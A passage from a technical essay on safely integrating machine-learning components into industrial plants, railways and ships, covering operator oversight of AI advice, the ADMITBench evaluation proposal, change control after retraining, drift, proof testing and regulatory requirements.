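Someone writing a business case can easily overlook the risk that a model will miss a failure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in six other countries, includes a fictional plan to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. Its measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness. A model that missed one serious failure in five could meet all three in a year without a serious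 failure. Elsewhere in the guidance, CISA tells owners to understand how many false negatives to expect, so the omission is probably accidental, but a hurried maintenance department could easily copy it.

### Operators with an AI adviser

The advisory argument depends on the person judging a warning or suggestion well when it arrives. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested 47 chemical engineering students on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each student handled three faults lasting 15 to 18 minutes, such as a failed pressure controller on the methanol tank. One group had an AI system that suggested which steps to take and what values to set, and the other group worked without it.

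Students with the AI reacted faster, recovered the plant sooner and reported a lower workload. The severity of the outcome, which ranged from a safe state to a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, was nearly the same in both groups. Students with the AI also scored lower on situational awareness, their grasp of what the plant was doing and would do next. The paper's abstract reports that awareness increased, but the comparison of the groups showed the opposite. In the hardest fault, which set off a flood of alarms, the AI group became less accurate and reported a higher workload.

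The experiment has one large gap on supervision, which is that it can't show how often people reject bad advice. The researchers designed the faults so that the AI's suggestions were close to ideal, and measured how well people follow good advice. An earlier experiment that they cite also measured the benefit of an aid, and found that 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors with a decision aid for nuclear plants.

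Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, report a wider experiment on the same simulator, with 92 participants in four groups, only one of which had the AI. Several participants didn't notice the AI's suggestion at first, and some skipped crucial steps while following it. Many preferred the written procedures on the screen and turned to the AI only when time was short. When the two seemed to conflict, people stopped using the AI. In the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none managed to.

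*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler aid, a list of alarms sorted by importance. The group using it made fewer errors in the alarm flood than a group with an unsorted list (p = 0.034), but not in the two easier faults. This evidence is modest because it comes from one of 31 comparisons between the groups, and one or two would probably reach that level by chance. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen made no significant difference to the outcome of any of the three faults.

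Most participants in these experiments were students with an hour of training, so experienced operators might do better. Abbas and colleagues examined a handful of participants closely and found that those who knew the industry best tended to rely on the procedures, while those with the least experience followed the AI. If this pattern holds more widely, the operators most likely to follow the AI's advice are also the least able to check it.

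There is less evidence from ship bridges and train cabs. The experiments on inland vessels measured how long people needed to take over, which was more than 20 seconds, but not whether they noticed an error. The German simulator studies measured how quickly train drivers spot an obstacle by themselves, but a driver who has watched a good detector for three months may look at the track less carefully.

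According to Markussen and colleagues, people who no longer take part in a task lose track of its state, come to assume that everything is fine, and tend to trust the system's output over their own judgment when the two conflict. They may eventually become trained "button pushers" who accept all of the system's proposals. The more reliable the system is, the less likely they are to take over when they should. Markussen and colleagues conclude that operators may not be able to serve as an independent safety barrier.

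When a controller makes fewer errors, its operators get less practice at catching them, which can cancel out the improvement in the software. Suppose a learned controller makes ten dangerous errors a year and its well-practised operators catch nine. A new version makes only two. If the operators, now out of practice, catch 40% of them, an average of 1.2 errors a year get through instead of one, and the plant is slightly less safe with the better controller.

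Ocean News' *Offshore Energy Industry Urged to Prioritize Safety in the Era of AI* covers a paper that DNV presented at an offshore conference in September 2025. The paper ranks unpredictable interactions between people and AI as the greatest threat to operational safety, above cyberattacks and equipment failures caused by AI. The survey figures published alongside it concern adoption, with 60% of respondents expecting to use AI in their operations within a year, up from 47% in 2024. They don't cover accidents, so they don't show whether the ranking is right. DNV does give a good example of the risk, in which an engineer uses generative AI to write the operating procedure for a new piece of equipment. If the procedure contains an error, an operator who later checks the equipment against it will not detect the error.

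### Testing the advice separately

Language models can already advise operators on what to do during a fault. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas et al., 2026) proposes a way to test this advice. It argues that existing tests commonly check whether a model has identified the fault, which matters but doesn't show whether the action it recommends is acceptable. A model may correctly identify a loss of reactor cooling and still recommend an action that relies on a suspect flow meter, breaks a procedure or comes too late. The correct diagnosis could also make an operator more willing to accept the bad recommendation.

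ADMITBench converts each piece of advice into a structured record containing the diagnosis, the proposed action, the evidence and the fallback. A conventional program then checks the record against a description of the plant:

1. The record is complete and refers to real equipment.
2. The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
3. The advice addresses the hazard that matters.
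4. The procedure and the model's level of authority permit the action.
5. A simulation or a set of rules finds the physical consequences acceptable.

Advice that fails any check gets no score, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for a dangerous action. "Hold", "verify" and "escalate" count as proper answers when the evidence is poor. In one distillation-column case, the model has to pass the decision to someone else because it lacks the authority to act.

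The authority levels correspond closely to the three jobs of a supervisor. An advisory model may explain and recommend checks, a supervised model may propose limited corrections for a person to approve, and a constrained autonomous model may propose actions within fixed limits. A model can't raise its own authority level by reporting that the situation is urgent.

Misra and colleagues released descriptions of two plants, a stirred reactor and a distillation column, and wrote both descriptions themselves. They report no results for any language model, so ADMITBench is so far a proposed test with a working program. They acknowledge that it only partly captures effects on operators.

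The last limit matters most for human supervision. Suppose a model gives operators 200 recommendations a year and 5% of them, or ten, are inadmissible. The operators would have to reject nine of those ten to justify the maximum tenfold credit for a barrier that depends on a person. ADMITBench could help estimate how many recommendations would be inadmissible, but only a trial with operators can show whether they would reject enough of them.

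Such a trial need not be large. The plant could put operators in a simulator and hide bad recommendations among many good ones. If the operators reject about 30 varied errors without accepting any, that supports a rejection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. If they accept one, the trial needs nearly 50 errors to support the same claim. The errors should be as rare as practical, because operators who expect them check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night shift.

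### What regulators ask of the supervisor

Under the IMO's MASS Code, the master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when not on board. This establishes who is accountable for a collision, but not that the master will notice the danger beforehand, particularly from a control room ashore that relies on the same cameras as the learned component. A flag state that wants to count the master as a safeguard needs separate evidence of what the master can see and how quickly the ship responds.

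In Norway, Havtil applies its existing rules on displays and training to AI. In an article on DNV's 2024 review, Havtil also stresses designing systems around the people who use them. The review gives companies four things to assess: whether operators have the capacity to respond, whether the display shows them what they need, whether their training covers faults, and whether management follows up. Operators' capacity to respond depends partly on staffing, so a company that halves its control room crew after installing a learned controller also changes this safeguard.

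CISA and its partners hold that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety. When AI only makes recommendations, they suggest putting each one through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They urge more caution when AI influences control directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices, and they advise owners to limit how much AI does this without a person involved. They also say staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check AI output by other means, including their own senses. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, because the models can invent plausible answers. Newer models are more reliable than those of 2025, which weakens this reason, but their remaining errors may be harder for an operator to catch.

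These demands are reasonable, but they mostly concern the supervisor's duties and equipment, and none sets a minimum share of errors that the supervisor must catch.

### When people do catch the errors

Defenders of human supervision reply that people catch errors no other layer can. Havtil gives this some support, noting that when an AI error raises no alarm, the barriers that people activate will work only if someone combines all the available information and realises that something is wrong. No shutdown system will detect that a pump smells of burning, or that the readings make no sense because a contractor is working on the wrong line.

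This is a good reason to keep people in the control room, but it isn't evidence that they will succeed. A plant should rely on them only where several conditions hold. One is that the person has information that doesn't come from the learned component. A track worker with an ultrasonic probe has such information, as does a ship's officer with a radar and a window, but a remote operator who sees only what the detector has marked does not. In a plant, as Markussen and colleagues point out, even raw measurements may pass through the same control software as the AI's output, so one fault could corrupt both.

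The error also has to be large enough for the operator to notice. If a process runs close to its limits, a small deviation may be dangerous long before it looks unusual. Knowing the process helps operators spot such errors, and Markussen and colleagues consider this knowledge far more valuable in most cases than knowing how the algorithm works. Their view is a useful corrective to the demand that every model be explainable. An operator who knows how the column behaves in cold weather can reject bad advice without an explanation of the model's output.

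Operators can also mistakenly stop a controller that is working, as the ENEOS operators considered doing when its moves looked unfamiliar. A plant that records how often operators intervene should also record how often they were right to do so.

Where these conditions are not met, Markussen and colleagues recommend that the industry look for ways to automate the independent barrier, so that it no longer depends on a person noticing a problem.

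### Verdict: rewritten

A learned component can meet the requirement that a competent person supervises it and can intervene, and still be unsafe. In the railway example, rails broke more often even though a competent planner reviewed every warning, and more training for the planner would not have helped.

The rewritten requirement should apply to each kind of error. For each, the applicant should state what would alert the supervisor, where that information comes from, and how much time remains to act. If nothing independent of the learned component would alert anyone, the error is unsupervised, and the component needs a failure-rate target for that error, even if it only advises. An applicant that wants credit for the supervisor, up to the usual factor of 10, should run a trial with hidden errors. A company that lengthens an inspection or test interval because it trusts a model should set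 a maximum miss rate for that model and keep the old interval on part of the line or plant to find out what the model misses.

Condition monitoring meets this requirement without a safety integrity level (SIL) as long as the existing tests continue. A learned process controller can meet it for slow changes that operators see on separate instruments, while the shutdown system still handles fast changes. On a ship, an officer on the bridge could receive credit for approving course changes in open water, but a remote master who relies on the learned component's cameras would receive little. A driverless train has nobody in the cab, and a remote operator who looks at the images only when the detector flags them for review will not see a person the detector has missed.

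## Change control, retraining and records

A supervisor who keeps correcting the same mistake will eventually ask the developer to fix the model. Safety standards allow such a change to a working system only after an impact analysis, renewed verification and approval. For a conventional program, engineers find the parts that the change affects and retest them. They cannot do this for a retrained network, because the effects of retraining are not confined to identifiable parts.

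### The conventional procedure

Suppose a plant wants to raise its reactor's trip limit from 40 to 42 bar. IEC (2016) sets out the procedure in clause 17 of IEC 61511:

1. Engineers analyse how the change could affect safety.
2. If it could, they return to the earliest stage of the work that it affects. Here they would recalculate how fast the shutdown valve must close.
3. An assessor reviews the plan and someone with authority approves it before work starts.
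4. Tests show that the change works and hasn't harmed the parts that nobody modified.
5. Staff update the documents and log the change.

According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), the assessor can finish only after engineers have revalidated the system "to the extent that it was modified". This keeps the procedure manageable, because the trip limit affects only one shutdown function and nobody has to retest the others. Under the earlier edition (IEC, 2003), any change to the logic required full proof testing, with some exceptions. Under the 2016 edition, only the functions that the change affects need a proof test.

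Finding those functions takes care. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* gives the example of new colours and alarms on an operator's screen. Such a change could slow the response to an alarm that the risk calculation relies on, yet engineers often treat it as harmless.

EN 50716 similarly requires rail developers to analyse the impact of a software change and repeat the affected stages. Under EU Regulation 402/2013, the company also judges whether the change is significant, taking into account recent smaller changes. Reassessment takes so long that suppliers update safety-critical rail software only every few months or years, according to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023).

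Clause 17 covers modifications to the safety instrumented system, but a learned controller like the one at ENEOS belongs to the ordinary control system, which appears only in a note. The 2003 note recommended that engineers review whether a change to the control system would affect the demands on the safety system. The 2016 note says only that they "can" do so. A plant could therefore retrain its controller every week without going through clause 17, even though a version that caused monthly trips could make accidents nearly 20 times as frequent. Many plants will have a general change procedure that covers retraining, but IEC 61511 doesn't guarantee it.

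### Why retraining affects everything

If an engineer fits a straight line to 20 points and then refits it with another point far to the right, the line tilts and its predictions change everywhere except at one position.

Training a network has a similar effect. In a basic training step on a new image *s*, the program changes the parameters θ to reduce the error *L* on that image:

θ(new) = θ − η ∇L(s)

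Here η is the size of the step, and ∇ shows how a quantity changes with each parameter. For any other image *x*, the network's output *f* then changes by approximately

Δf(x) ≈ −η ∇f(x) · ∇L(s)

The shared effect is zero only if the two sets of changes are at right angles, which is unlikely for a person in snow and a person on dry track. It is often useful, since learning about snow may also help in fog. But an engineer can't use a list of the changed parameters to find which answers became worse, because nobody can trace a requirement to particular parameters.

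### A detector retrained for snow

Suppose a train's detector works well on dry track but badly in snow, so its developer adds 2,000 snow images and retrains it.

| | Dry track | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with people | 95% | 5% |
| People the old model misses | 1% | 20% |
| People the retrained model misses | Unknown until retested | 5% |

The old model misses 1.95% of people overall (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20). The new one misses 1.2% if its miss rate on dry track stays at 1%, but if that rate rises to 1.8%, the improvement disappears. The developer therefore has to repeat the dry-track tests, even though the update was not intended to change performance on dry track.

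Suppose the railway has recordings of 10,000 dry encounters, and the old and new models each miss 100 people. Although the totals match, a case-by-case comparison might show that the new model finds 40 people the old one missed and misses 40 the old one found. If 30 of the 40 people only the new model misses are wearing white, the network may have learned to treat pale shapes as snow. The winter correction would then put people in white clothing in more danger during the summer.

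A computer can replay recordings far faster than a railway can collect them, but recordings become less useful as tests the more they are reused. If each version that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the developer tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is up to 64%. An assessor should keep some recordings that the developer never sees and replace them regularly.

Replaying records works less well for testing a retrained process controller. Old pressure readings show how the plant responded to the old controller, but the retrained one would move the valves differently. The developer needs to test it in a simulator or a supervised trial.

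The railway could also keep the old model for dry track and train a second one for snow, with a conventional program switching between them. The dry-track model would not change, so engineers would only have to test the snow model and the switch. This would restore the boundary that clause 17 relies on, provided the train can reliably detect snow on the line.

### When the model stays the same and the world changes

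Freezing a model fixes its parameters, but its miss rate can still change when its inputs do. In *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF, the French rail safety authority, list several possible causes: ageing sensors, replacement sensors with a different sensitivity, a different windscreen tint and new mountings for signal lights. On a ship, a tall deck cargo might block part of a camera's view. In a plant, a new feedstock could make a distillation column respond more slowly than it did when the controller was trained.

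Change control catches these problems only if someone recognises their causes as changes. A new model of camera will probably need a change form, but a windscreen from another supplier might not. No form covers changes in the surroundings, such as a winter in which more people wear dark coats.

Conventional protection can decay in the same way. Schneider Electric's *IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a safety system whose design hadn't changed since installation and whose devices had regular proof tests. But demands on it came more often than its designers had assumed, and at the actual rate the plant needed 100 times more risk reduction than it had. IEC therefore requires plants to check that the assumptions in the hazard analysis still hold. This is harder for a learned component because many of its assumptions are implicit in the training data and nobody has written them down.

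### A proof test for a learned component

Plants test shutdown systems regularly because, as HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains, hidden dangerous failures become more likely over time. A learned component needs a similar test, but its hidden failures can be in the software, the sensors or the surroundings. For a train's obstacle detector, the test could have these parts:

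| Part tested | What staff do | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Check that the installed file matches the approved one, then run images with known answers | A corrupted file, the wrong version or a faulty processor |
| Sensors | Place dummies at known distances beside a test track | A misaligned camera or an unsuitable windscreen |
| Surroundings | Label a fresh sample of encounters from service | New clothing, vegetation or kinds of traffic |

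A frozen model could pass the software check for 30 years while missing more and more people. Of the three checks, only the fresh sample is likely to reveal this, and it is also the most expensive. Its labels have to come from people or independent sensors. Suppose the detector missed 5% of people when it entered service, and the railway's limit is 10%. In 300 fresh encounters, the railway would expect 15 misses at the original rate and 30 at the limit. If it restricts the detector at 22 or more misses, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in 20 at either rate.

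If the miss rate rises by four percentage points a year, it reaches the limit after 15 months, so a yearly test would probably catch the problem in time. But snow can arrive overnight, and a test in July doesn't show how the system performs in it. The railway should therefore test before each season and after any work on the cameras.

Such a test will still have gaps. HSE points out that ordinary proof tests have them too. For example, staff can't fire a canister of explosion-suppressing powder without destroying it. Similarly, a railway has to put a dummy instead of a child in front of a moving train, and the dummy may be easier to detect.

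Staff can repair and retest a valve that fails a test, but they usually fix a failed model by retraining it, which restarts the change procedure. Until that procedure is complete, a train that uses the model needs a restriction, such as a lower speed.

Condition monitoring needs no separate test as long as the plant keeps up its routine valve tests.

### The French authority's three conditions

EPSF would authorise a system containing a learned component only if the subsystem with the component meets three conditions:

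- Certifiable: the company can determine and demonstrate an accuracy level for each output within a stated scope of use, and it monitors whether that level lasts.
- Reproducible in service: after an incident, investigators can make the subsystem repeat what it did.
- Auditable: the people who investigate an event or rely on the output have the skills and tools to examine it critically.

Certification has to remain valid throughout operation and maintenance. Boucault and colleagues ask whether the railway's existing process for approving changes is enough for this, and whether certificates need periodic review. The existing process probably isn't enough without periodic review, because some relevant changes, such as drift, are never submitted for approval.

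To reproduce an event, investigators need the subsystem in the same state and the data it received. EPSF concludes that, for now, learning must stop before the model enters service, but it also asks whether freezing the model is necessary and sufficient. Freezing is not strictly sufficient, because investigators can't reproduce a frozen model's output if nobody recorded the image it received. It is not strictly necessary either, because a component that learns in service could save a dated copy of its parameters after every update, though freezing is simpler.

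Recording the images is a practical problem because a one-megapixel greyscale camera taking ten images a second produces about 720 gigabytes in a 20-hour day. Compression would save space, but many methods alter the pixels slightly, and the network might then produce a different output. EPSF leaves open whether to record the raw sensor data or the processed data that enters the model. The processed data would show what the model received, but only the raw data would reveal a fault in the processing.

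An audit is harder when less time is available. A specialist team investigating a collision may have weeks and can bring in outside experts. Someone also has to decide quickly whether the detector might be to blame, because if it is, the railway might have to stop using every identical detector. Staff who receive advice from a model during operation have the least time.

### Repeated development and assessment

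The safe.trAIn project, whose method for writing requirements appeared earlier, also proposed a process for releasing new versions of a model. Zeller and colleagues expect retraining to be necessary when the train behaves unexpectedly, when its surroundings change, or when new laws require additional tests. They link the engineering of the train, the preparation of data and models, and the safety case, so that each new version goes through the same steps:

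1. Developers test the model by itself.
2. They test it with the rest of the software in a simulation.
3. They repeat the tests on the train's own type of computer, with physical sensors.
4. The model runs on a train in shadow mode, in which it records data but controls nothing.
5. It controls the train in field tests.
6. Independent assessors review the updated safety case.
7. The train enters service, and data from its operation help developers improve the next version.

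Shadow mode would suit the snow detector. The railway could run the old and new models on the same train and have people check every disagreement. This comparison would miss cases where both models overlook the same person, but the retraining would not have caused those.

Automation can speed up most of the testing, but the independent assessment could still delay each release. Zeller and colleagues list reusing earlier results for a changed system as an open challenge. Until someone solves it, a railway that wants four releases a year may need four nearly full assessments.

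Some AI tools run in the cloud, and their suppliers change the models behind them. A developer who uses such a tool to label snow images might get different labels for the same images a year later. CENELEC's draft amendment to EN 50716 asks developers to consider keeping local copies, and to record the versions of any changing models, data sets and external services. They may need the supplier's help to do this.

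The new text covers support tools but not the model on the train, which needs at least as good a record. That record needs to include the model's parameters, training data, settings and test results, and which trains carry which version. Without the training data, a developer who finds that the model misses people wearing white can't check whether the training images of snow caused the problem.

### ARC-2 and distance from a certified baseline

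Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose "delta management" for autonomous robots. The name may suggest that assessors would recheck only the difference between two versions. In fact the proposal is to measure how far a system has moved from its certified condition, and to re-evaluate it when the distance becomes too large. If *B* is the set of certified states and *S(t)* is the system's state at time *t*, the distance is

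Δ(t) = inf ‖S(t) − b‖, over all b in B

This is the distance to the nearest certified state, and it is zero while the system is inside *B*. Eide and Holt apply the idea separately to the model, its tested abilities, its performance in service and its environment. A system that becomes worse loses permissions automatically, but only a person can approve wider ones. The new test set must include any confirmed failure that leads to recertification.

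The most useful idea for handling drift is to treat the environment separately. If the surroundings change gradually and the model doesn't, the operator has to recertify the system or revise its operating domain. However, Eide and Holt would not restrict the system during this review. That seems unsafe for a train, since a review that begins in December might not finish before the snow has melted, and the train could run without restrictions all winter.

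ARC-2 is a company's proposal with no experimental results or tested limits, and it acknowledges that nobody can yet calculate the distance as a single number. It does not justify skipping the dry-track tests after retraining for snow, because two versions with very similar parameters may still produce different outputs for a person in white.

### Learning in service

A component that learns in service changes without anyone submitting a request. The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from January 2027, allows this under conditions. As adopted in 2023, it requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The machine may not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if this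 could create a hazard. The regulation also requires a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus.

The regulation excludes trains and seagoing ships, so it matters most for machinery in process plants, such as a compressor with a learned protection function. A frozen network can fail to detect a worker's hand just as easily as one that is still learning, but a manufacturer could argue that it is no longer "self-evolving" and therefore needs no outside assessment.

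Limits on learning work best when a system has few parameters to adjust. Suppose a controller may adjust one coefficient between 0.9 and 1.1 as a catalyst ages. Engineers can test both ends of the range and many values between them, then enforce the range in conventional code. They can't test the permitted combinations for a network with a million adjustable parameters. Eide and Holt suggest a change envelope that a regulator approves in advance, like the plans the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for medical software. The envelope would have to limit the network's behaviour, because limits on individual parameters would do little to constrain it.

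### Frozen models or controlled updates

A frozen model is easier to assess and investigate, and evidence of its safety builds up in service. The earlier fleet of a thousand trains must run for about four years without a dangerous failure to support a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the developer replaces the model every three months, each version runs for only 1.8 million hours across the fleet, which is enough to support a rate of about 1.6×10⁻⁶ per hour.

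But freezing a model also preserves its known faults. If the fleet encounters 50 people in snow each winter, the old detector misses ten on average and the retrained one two or three. A railway that refuses the update for the sake of its records therefore fails to detect seven or eight more people each winter, on average.

A railway can get most of the benefits of both frozen models and continuous learning by freezing each version and replacing it only through an approved release. When it discovers a serious fault, it should restrict the operating domain at once, for example by requiring a driver in snow. This gives the developer time to retrain and test the model properly. Continuous learning adds little for an obstacle detector, and the detector could learn a mistake that endangers someone before anyone has checked it.

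### Verdict: rewritten

A detector that is never modified can meet the requirement "no change without impact analysis, renewed verification and approval" for 20 years and still become unsafe because its operating environment has changed. The requirement therefore has to cover changes in the environment as well as changes to the system. The operator should list the conditions that the safety evidence depends on, test on a schedule whether they still hold, and decide in advance which results will require it to restrict or withdraw the component.

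Retraining should count as replacing the component. The developer should repeat the tests for the whole operating domain and examine every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A smaller set of tests is acceptable only where a separate, unchanged model still handles the conditions those tests leave out. The records should let an investigator rebuild the version involved in an event and replay its inputs.

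In process plants, the rule should also apply to learned controllers outside the safety system, which would make IEC's note a requirement. These plants can meet the rule fairly easily if they keep a conventional controller available during each trial. A ship's operator would have to recheck the vessel detector before using it in waters with different traffic. For a driverless train, the hardest part is likely to be finding enough new encounters with people on the track, since a well-run railway has very few.
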